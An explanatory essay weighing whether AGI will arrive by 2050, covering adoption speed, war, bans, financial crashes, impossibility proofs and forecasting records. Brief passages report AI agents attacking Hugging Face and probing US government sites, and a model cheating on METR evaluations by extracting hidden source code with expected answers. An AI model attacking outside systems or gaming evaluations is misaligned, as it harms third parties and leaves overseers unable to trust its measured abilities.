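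American factories are their main example. Before electricity, one large steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through shafts, gears and belts. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one, but this didn't bring the efficiency they expected. The real gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the building around the flow of production. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says this change took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

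The obvious objection is that AGI, unlike an electric motor, could redesign a factory. It could also run new firms that had no old habits to change. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century equipment, although the cost of the delay is well known. A brilliant AI engineer wouldn't change that if regulators and governments couldn't agree on a replacement. This answer is good for regulated industries but weaker for software or advertising, where new companies can start quickly.

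In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they clarify that they predict slow effects "not because capabilities will hit a wall"; they expect gradual effects even if AI improves rapidly. They add that disappointment with a new model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view. They concede in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. By July 2026 Narayanan had put that condition up front, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. Even then, he doesn't think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

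None of this is a forecast that AGI won't exist by 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, and they doubt that people would necessarily recognize AGI even after someone had built it. One reader, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, understood them to expect something very like AGI within a few decades and objected mainly to the word "normal". Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but replies that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. theahura thinks the only remaining disagreement is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and the history of electricity can't settle that.

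The slow-adoption argument is strongest against the claim that AI will have transformed the economy by 2050. If AGI took 40 years to change the economy, as electricity did to change factories, it would have had to exist by 2010 for the change to be complete by 2050. Even if the change took only 20 years, AGI would have to exist by 2030.

### Ability and adoption

People are taking up AI quickly by some measures and slowly by others. Alphabet reported in October 2026 that its Gemini app had reached a billion users and that its models were processing more than four times as much text as a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that having access to a tool isn't the same as using it seriously. ChatGPT offered reasoning models for almost a year before GPT-5, but less than 1% of users used them on any given day. About 12% of US doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis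 in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

Slow adoption doesn't prove that AI can't do the work. Careless sceptics assume it does, typically arguing that "If AI were so capable, it would show up in the productivity figures." But reasoning models had their abilities for almost a year while hardly anyone used them, and electric motors worked for decades before factories became much more productive.

Growth in radiology jobs doesn't show that AI is bad at reading scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. He was wrong about the jobs and has withdrawn the prediction. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. But the clinic also uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Radiologists do more than read scans,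 and cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them.

Slow adoption is some evidence about an AI's ability when there are few barriers to adoption. If an AI could do a freelance designer's whole job for a tenth of the price, some clients would switch within months, since switching requires no new laws or buildings. If hardly any did, the AI probably couldn't do the job yet. But a direct test such as the Remote Labor Index gives better evidence.

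Believers make the opposite mistake and assume that people will use an ability as soon as it exists. The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025) recalls Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. People also cite ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months as proof that adoption is no longer slow. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a year later it apparently had only 200 million, because the curious had all signed up at the start.

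## Could war, law or a financial crash stop the work?

Even if people work out how to build AGI well before 2050, a war that cuts off the supply of chips, a government ban or a loss of investment could keep them from building it by then. Five of the ten steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast concern events of this kind. The worry is reasonable, since AI depends on a few factories and a few very large investors. But most interruptions end, and a temporary one lowers a forecast for 2050 much less than people tend to assume.

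### What a delay does to a forecast

Suppose a serious interruption has a 2% chance of starting in each of the 24 years from 2027 to 2050. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38%. The forecast for AGI by 2050 should fall by less than that, because some interruptions wouldn't change whether AGI arrives in time. A five-year delay would make AGI miss the deadline only if it would otherwise have arrived between 2046 and 2050. AGI due in 2035 would arrive in 2040, and AGI due in 2060 would miss the deadline anyway.

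Take again the forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 30% by 2040 and 45% by 2050, and suppose she spreads the chance evenly within each period. Only 7.5 points of her 45% fall in the last five years. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2050 then depends on how long the interruption lasts:

| Effect of an interruption | 2% chance a year | 5% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 45% | 45% |
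| Delays AGI by 5 years | 42% | 40% |
| Delays AGI by 10 years | 40% | 36% |
| Stops the work until after 2050 | 36% | 27% |

A permanent ban lowers her forecast the most because it also removes the chance of AGI in the 2030s and early 2040s. But a 2% chance each year of such a ban starting lowers it by only nine percentage points, since the ban may never come or may come too late. That chance would have to be roughly one in three every year for bans alone to push her forecast below 5%.

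Some forecasts already allow for interruptions, so adjusting them for interruptions again would count the same risk twice. The 2047 survey date for HLMI leaves interruptions out, so a sceptic can fairly adjust it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, criticises AI forecasters for often leaving out such shocks without saying so.

### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan dominates advanced chipmaking, and even American factories send their chips there for packaging, the final stage of production, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. New factories won't change this quickly. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that current projects should raise US chip capacity by about 50% by 2030, but that would still be only about 10% of world output.

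The essay on Taiwan quotes probabilities from Manifold, a prediction market, of 22% for a Chinese invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Its writer, who is not a China expert, thought the first figure was a bit high. Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026) reports that a senior US diplomat said in October 2026 that investors were overestimating the risk of a conflict by the following year. US intelligence agencies believe that China has no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. But China's armed forces are still practising, and in November American analysts said that a large naval exercise might have been a rehearsal for isolating the island, according to UA.News' *Аналітики припустили навчання Китаю з ізоляції Тайваню*.

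Estimates of the delay vary far more than estimates of the risk. The essay cites a report that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, and a prediction that world processor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. A 20-month delay would lower the forecast in the table by at most 2.5 points. A 15-year delay would push every date after 2035 past 2050, lowering the forecast by 25 points if war were certain and by about nine at Manifold's 37% probability of war. Fifteen years looks pessimistic, because a war in Taiwan would leave most existing data centres running, and chip factories in Arizona and South Korea might survive. But if the 15-year estimate is right, a war over Taiwan is the strongest reason on this list to expect AGI after 2050.

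A war has already tested a weaker version of this argument. After the US and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined whether this would hurt chip production, since the Persian Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported gas. Gas prices in Asia rose by about 70%, but TSMC's electricity bill was under 3% of its revenue, so power would have to cost well over ten times as much to threaten production. Epoch expected some data centres in Europe and Asia to suffer, and thought that the loss of Gulf investment might matter most. GPT-6 Astra came out after the war began and before late November, when Iran's foreign minister still insisted that the strait would stay closed until Washington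 met Iran's demands, according to The Rio Times' *Iran Strike-Pause Odds Rise to 94.5%* (2026).

### A wider catastrophe

A war between great powers could do far more damage than the loss of one island's factories. The Rio Times' *Odds of a Russian Strike on EU Hit 64%* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a Russian strike on an EU country by the end of 2027 at 64%. But little money was behind that price, with about $5,600 traded in a day, and a single missile wouldn't stop AI research in California or Beijing. AI has also kept advancing through recent crises. It has improved fastest since 2022, while Russia has been fighting in Ukraine, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people.

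Only something much worse, such as a large nuclear war, would probably stop the work for decades. Nobody has a good base rate for that, because nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945. If the yearly chance is 0.2%, the chance by 2050 is about 5%, which lowers the forecaster's 45% by roughly one point.

AI might cause the catastrophe itself. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. That figure can't simply be added to the case against AGI by 2050, because a disaster caused by AGI would happen after AGI was built. A disaster caused by weaker AI could come before AGI, and would most likely affect the timeline by leading to a strict law.

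### A pause or a ban

So far the only pauses have been voluntary and short. OpenAI stopped training its latest models in July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It stopped again in September while it reviewed unexpected behaviour by agents on US government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the second pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days by the company's count.

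Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a much longer pause. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, and would ban superintelligence altogether. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields of cognition or could destroy or disempower humanity. AGI only has to match people, but it would be hard to build without coming close to the banned level. The ban also covers "precursor" abilities, including an AI deceiving people or modifying its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

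Both versions of the bill were still in committee in late 2026. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and in a September poll 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", but the Associated Press found no consensus on what a law should contain. President Trump prefers voluntary measures, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. A ban is therefore unlikely before he leaves office in January 2029. This is weak evidence about the 2030s and 2040s, because Americans will elect a president six more times before the end of 2050.

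On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They argue that the companies endanger the public and so break California's unfair competition law. Florida has separately asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Even if the nonprofits won everything they asked for, the ruling would bind only five companies, which would appeal.

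National rivalry is probably the strongest of several pressures against a lasting ban. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September. Casar told reporters that some people in the tech industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Chinese companies are thought to be months behind American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, so they could continue the work during an American pause. They would probably be slower, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Rivalry can also delay AGI. Lawfare raises the possibility that Chinese leaders might try to sabotage American work if they believed the US was close to a breakthrough.

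A ban would become harder to enforce every year as computing gets cheaper. The House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about a fiftieth of what Grok 4 used. A run of that size costs about $7 million with the chips and prices used earlier for Grok 4. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, it will cost about $130,000 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of organisations in many countries instead of a handful.

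Still, a lasting ban is conceivable. Many countries have banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody is known to have done it in the thirty years since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. But AGI would offer large commercial and military advantages, while cloning a person offers hardly any. A ban that held until 2050 would probably need the US and China to agree on it. Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed to share information about AI's dangers, which is a start, but Trump said soon afterwards that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

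### A financial crash

AI funding has slumped twice before, in periods researchers call "AI winters". The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that the field had failed to deliver what it had promised, and the government stopped funding AI at most universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also cut its support. Funding recovered around 1980, when companies began buying expert systems. The second winter began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and historians date its end anywhere from 1993 to about 2000.

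The winters therefore lasted between six and 13 years, but research continued through both. In 1974 Paul Werbos described how to train neural networks by backpropagation, the method developers still use. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits. Chips also kept getting cheaper, because people were buying them for ordinary computers. Neural networks needed fast chips anyway, so the winters probably delayed AI by less time than they lasted.

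A crash now could do more harm, because AI companies pay for much of the progress in chips. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its October record, and an index of chip companies was 43% below its June peak, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded almost 18%, which suggested that lenders doubted it would repay them. The European Central Bank has warned that one AI company's failure could spread to others because they have commitments to each other and own each other's shares, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

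Much of the spending is already under contract. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) gives Bloomberg's total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. These contracts make a sudden stop less likely, although companies in trouble can renegotiate them.

If the crash comes anyway and spending on AI chips falls by three quarters, the smaller budget would buy as much computing power as before after about three and a half years, provided chips kept improving at the current rate. If spending only halved, it would take less than two years. *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, an essay by someone who expects AGI soon and tried to argue the opposite, suggests that halving AI funding could delay AGI from 2030 to 2060, but gives no calculation.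 A 30-year delay would require something more, such as chip progress ending or most researchers leaving the field permanently, and neither happened in the AI winters.

### Share prices and the technology

In 2026 AI shares fell several times because AI had become better or cheaper, so people who take such a fall as a sign that the technology has failed can be wrong. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that software shares dropped after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, because investors feared that AI agents would take software companies' customers. Memory-chip makers fell when Google found a way to run models with much less memory. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the server makers Dell and HPE fell in November even though they had just raised their sales forecasts.

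Share prices help show how easily companies can raise money for the next data centre, and so bear on one possible cause of delay, but they are poor evidence about what AI can do. Anthropic's shares traded 11% below their offer price on 25 November and about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is a rise of roughly 60% in nine days, during which Claude changed little.

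## Is there a proof that human-level AI is out of reach?

A war or a crash could delay AGI, but a valid proof that machines can't match people would rule it out permanently. Several people say they have one. If such a proof would also rule out the human brain, a physical object that learns to do human work from limited experience, one of its premises must be wrong. The same is true if it would rule out AI systems people already use.

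### Learning to act like a person

The most rigorous attempt at a proof comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a computer could do it in principle, but they claim that finding the right program by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They conclude that any AI people build "within the next few decades or so" is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

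They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. The engineer can collect examples of situations, each paired with something a person might do in it, and the examples contain no errors. Any learning method is allowed, including ones nobody has invented yet. The finished program has to fit into a fixed amount of memory, and it only has to do slightly better than chance. If there are |B| possible behaviours, and people might show |Bₛ| of them in situation s, a random choice looks human with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. The program A must satisfy

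Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

Their proof connects this task to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara analysed in 2022. In that problem, someone receives strings of n bits, each with a yes-or-no label, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They must decide which is true. Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which most computer scientists think no fast method exists.

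Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone facing Hirahara's task could run it on the examples several times and test each resulting program on fresh ones. If any program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, there is almost certainly no perfect program. This would solve Hirahara's task quickly, so Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

### Any pattern, or the human one?

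The mathematics may well be right, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified the problem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The examples in Hirahara's task can follow any pattern, however hard to learn, so the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern a short program could produce. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and van Rooij and colleagues give no reason to think that it is among the hard ones. The same reasoning would imply that learning to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012.

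Guerzhoy argues that the proof would be hard to repair, because someone would first have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove theorems about it. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. A method that is hopeless with arbitrary strings of bits may be good at language. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machine learning will reach AGI. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest, restates the result without addressing Guerzhoy's objection.

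People routinely get around NP-hardness. Finding the shortest route through a thousand towns is NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day because they don't need the best route for every possible map. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would get if such problems were easy. The online essay *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that theorems of this type mostly describe what happens to fully general methods as problems grow without limit. The theorem doesn't specify how long a situation's description must be before learning becomes infeasible, so it can't show that an accountant's working day is too complicated to learn.

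Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the success of existing AI by saying that its likeness to people disappears under rigorous testing. That may be true of some systems, but their own theorem sets a very low bar relative to chance. If a behaviour is a typed reply of 100 characters, almost no random string is even English, so a chatbot that answered one question in a thousand sensibly would beat chance by a huge margin. Existing chatbots do far better than that.

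The human brain is also a problem for van Rooij and colleagues' argument, since children learn to behave like people from a few years of examples. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes a similar point about evolution. If no physical process could produce human-level language in a reasonable time, then either these supposedly hard problems are easy after all, or people emerged through an exponentially unlikely event. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution didn't work by copying examples of human behaviour. That is fair, but AI companies also train models by rewarding successful attempts, which a theorem about copying doesn't cover.

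### Can mathematics model a person?

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible, however much time and computing power anyone has. They call a person living in a society a complex system, meaning one that keeps changing, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially and that computers can only run mathematical models, so no computer can reproduce what people do.

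Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base their argument on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, but someone who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she started with. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents. A forecast for a typical player based on the group average would be badly wrong.

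Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar flaw. The theory behind it guarantees good results on new data only if that data comes from the same distribution as the training data, and human life keeps producing situations outside that distribution.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that no guarantee exists, but a system can work without one. Nobody can guarantee that a new employee will cope with whatever happens next year, yet most do. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence, and they think the mind is entirely physical. So by their own account, at least one physical system copes with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of it. They need a further reason why a computer couldn't, and "computers can only run models" isn't enough, because a program may act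 well using a partial model. Waymo's cars, for example, share the road with pedestrians and other drivers, all of them complex systems in this sense, and they crash less often than people do on the streets Waymo has mapped.

*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares an AI's partial imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partly imitates the weather. The comparison is apt, but it supports the opposing view. Airlines rely on weather forecasts every day despite this limit, and a partial imitation of the mind that could do most jobs would be AGI.

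Their critics have used two theoretical arguments against them, and Landgrebe and Smith answer both fairly well:

- **Universal approximation.** A large enough neural network can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. If human behaviour is such a function, some network matches it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training would ever find that network.
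- **Simulating the brain.** The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They reply that this is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of a brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles.

These replies show that the critics haven't proved AGI is achievable, but not that AGI is impossible. In any case, the large AI companies aren't trying to copy a brain particle by particle.

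Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems and signs that models had memorised some answers. Memorised answers raise models' scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks don't show that their thesis is correct.

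### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas's version, which has four steps:

1. Any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules that never leads to a contradiction) that can do simple arithmetic has a true sentence that it can't prove.
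2. A machine is a formal system in physical form.
3. A person can see that the machine's unprovable sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something the machine can't. This holds for any machine, so no machine is equal to a human mind.

The third step is the weakest. A system's unprovable sentence amounts to "this system can't prove this sentence", and a person can be sure it is true only if she knows that the system is consistent. She may know that about a few axioms of arithmetic, but nobody can inspect the billions of weights in a language model and see that it will never contradict itself. She can prove that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, but the system can prove that too.

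People also contradict themselves. Alan Turing pointed out in 1948, thirteen years before Lucas published, that the argument works only if the machine never makes errors, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence" (quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009). A machine that sometimes makes mistakes can believe the unprovable sentence for good reasons and be right, as a mathematician can. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) gives a related argument that doesn't use Gödel's theorem, but it concludes only that at least some person can't be both computable and sound, which roughly means never wrong, and few people would claim to be sound.

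Penrose anticipated the objection that mathematicians might follow rules too complicated for them to understand. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he answered it with a subtler version of his argument. Critics usually reply that this version still requires mathematicians to know that their own reasoning is sound.

Lucas's argument also fails when applied to a person. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley asked readers to consider a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't make him less intelligent than everyone else or unable to do his job. Even if Penrose is right, AGI might still be possible. As Guerzhoy explains, Penrose allows that thinking may be some kind of computation, though not one an ordinary computer can perform. Someone might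 then build a machine that uses whatever physics the brain uses.

### False statements that no model can avoid

Other proofs concern hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved that no language model can answer every question correctly. They numbered all the models and all the questions, then defined the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The proof is valid, but the same method works on a numbered list of people, and people do their jobs without being right about everything.

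In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues study facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues say this doesn't make false statements inevitable, because a model can answer "I don't know". They blame developers' tests, most of which give no credit for that answer, so a model scores better on average by guessing a birthday, even with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

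Models vary a lot in how often they guess. When Astra doesn't know an answer, it guesses little more than half as often as its predecessor did. A mathematical limit doesn't fall that far from one model to the next, so at least the older model was guessing well above any minimum that exists. People also make mistakes at work, and employers manage this by checking the work that matters. AGI has to be wrong no more often than people are, which is much easier than never being wrong.

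### What an impossibility claim does to a forecast

Careless versions of these arguments circulate online, stated more confidently than the originals. In *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, a 2025 post on the forum Hacker News, ICBTheory declares general intelligence impossible under certain conditions: "Not morally, not practically. Mathematically." One reason given is that most real-world problems are incompressible, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than the problem itself. If that stopped a computer, it would stop a brain too. *The Complexity Cliff* infers from the difficulty of NP-hard problems that AI will be slower to improve itself, although its title applies the limit to humans as well.

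The brain's existence shows that matter can do human work, but not that engineers will build a machine that does it by 2050, or ever. People who say it makes AGI inevitable are therefore claiming too much. Van Rooij and colleagues use a line from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, "Flying pigs are also possible in principle", to make this point.

None of the proofs supports a particular date. Van Rooij and colleagues mention the next few decades, but their theorem doesn't specify a timeframe, and Lucas, Landgrebe and Smith say human-level AI will never arrive. A forecaster who takes such claims seriously should therefore lower her probability for every date by the same proportion. If she gives AGI a 45% chance by 2050 and decides there is a 5% chance that one of the proofs is right, her forecast falls to about 43%. To lower it below 5% for this reason alone, she would have to be about 89% sure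 that AGI is impossible.

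## Have slow forecasts been more accurate than fast ones?

Among forecasts made since 2020 that have now come due, slow ones (those that expected AI to reach a milestone late) have mostly been further off than fast ones on test scores and mathematics. Both sides have made large mistakes about AI's effects outside the laboratory. There are now enough of these forecasts to check an argument often made by sceptics who don't claim to have a proof, that a late date for AGI is the safe one because people in AI always promise too much too soon.

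### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. This was the tournament in which superforecasters gave 2081 as their date for AGI. It had 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of them were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

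| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who makes many forecasts will sometimes see a 9% event happen, but four such events out of four suggests a systematic error. It is hard to say how strongly this counts against the superforecasters. Each result was between two and four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on theirs. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would give about 65. But all four resulted largely from the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so the combined ratio is probably closer to that of a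 single result than to 65.

The experts' forecasts were too slow as well, but both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So experts neither always underestimate new technology nor always overestimate it.

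Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, the typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen.

### The expert panel

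The institute's later panel, LEAP, has repeated the mistake on a smaller scale. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had together.

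In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of the year, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

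Models have improved since then, so the panel's forecast was almost certainly too low, though the exact size of the error is unknown. METR finds that horizons at 50% and 80% reliability follow very similar trends. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, as METR's latest trend implies, it reached about 11 hours by late November, while the median expert had expected eight hours in 2030.

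Measurement has become the harder problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

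Even a forecaster who allowed for faster progress underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, while the trend of the previous six years, she explains, implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, roughly the level she had given only a 20% chance of exceeding.

### The Riemann hypothesis

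In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, 14 years before the deadline, and the proof has been checked by computer, according to Zvi in *AI #196*.

The median expert said 60%, which was on the right side of the question. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The median expert scores 0.4², or 0.16. The most optimistic quarter, who said 81% or more, score 0.04 or better, and the most pessimistic quarter, who said 30% or less, score 0.49 or worse.

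The timing was the bigger surprise. If the yearly chance were constant, a 60% chance over 15 years would mean about 6% in the first year, and most experts presumably thought success was less likely in the early years than in the later ones. One early success doesn't show that everything else will come early too. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a program can check every step of a proof. But sceptics can no longer cite the Millennium Problems as something AI won't manage for decades.

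### Brooks and Marcus

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has held himself more accountable than most sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about AI, driverless cars and space travel, and he has graded them every New Year's Day since. He marked each prediction "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050, when he would be 95.

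Brooks was right that driverless cars would spread far more slowly than the industry was promising in 2018, but his forecast for driverless taxis was too slow. He expected no service that would take passengers wherever they chose in a major American city, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks has stressed that remote staff still help driverless cars that get stuck, which is true, but the wording of his forecast allowed for such help. He also expected the field to agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. Large language models became the next big thing in that period, but they are a form of deep learning.

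The predictions that matter most here can't be judged yet. Brooks doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and he labeled a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does "not in my lifetime". Anyone who agrees with him will doubt AGI by 2050, at least if AGI has to do physical work.

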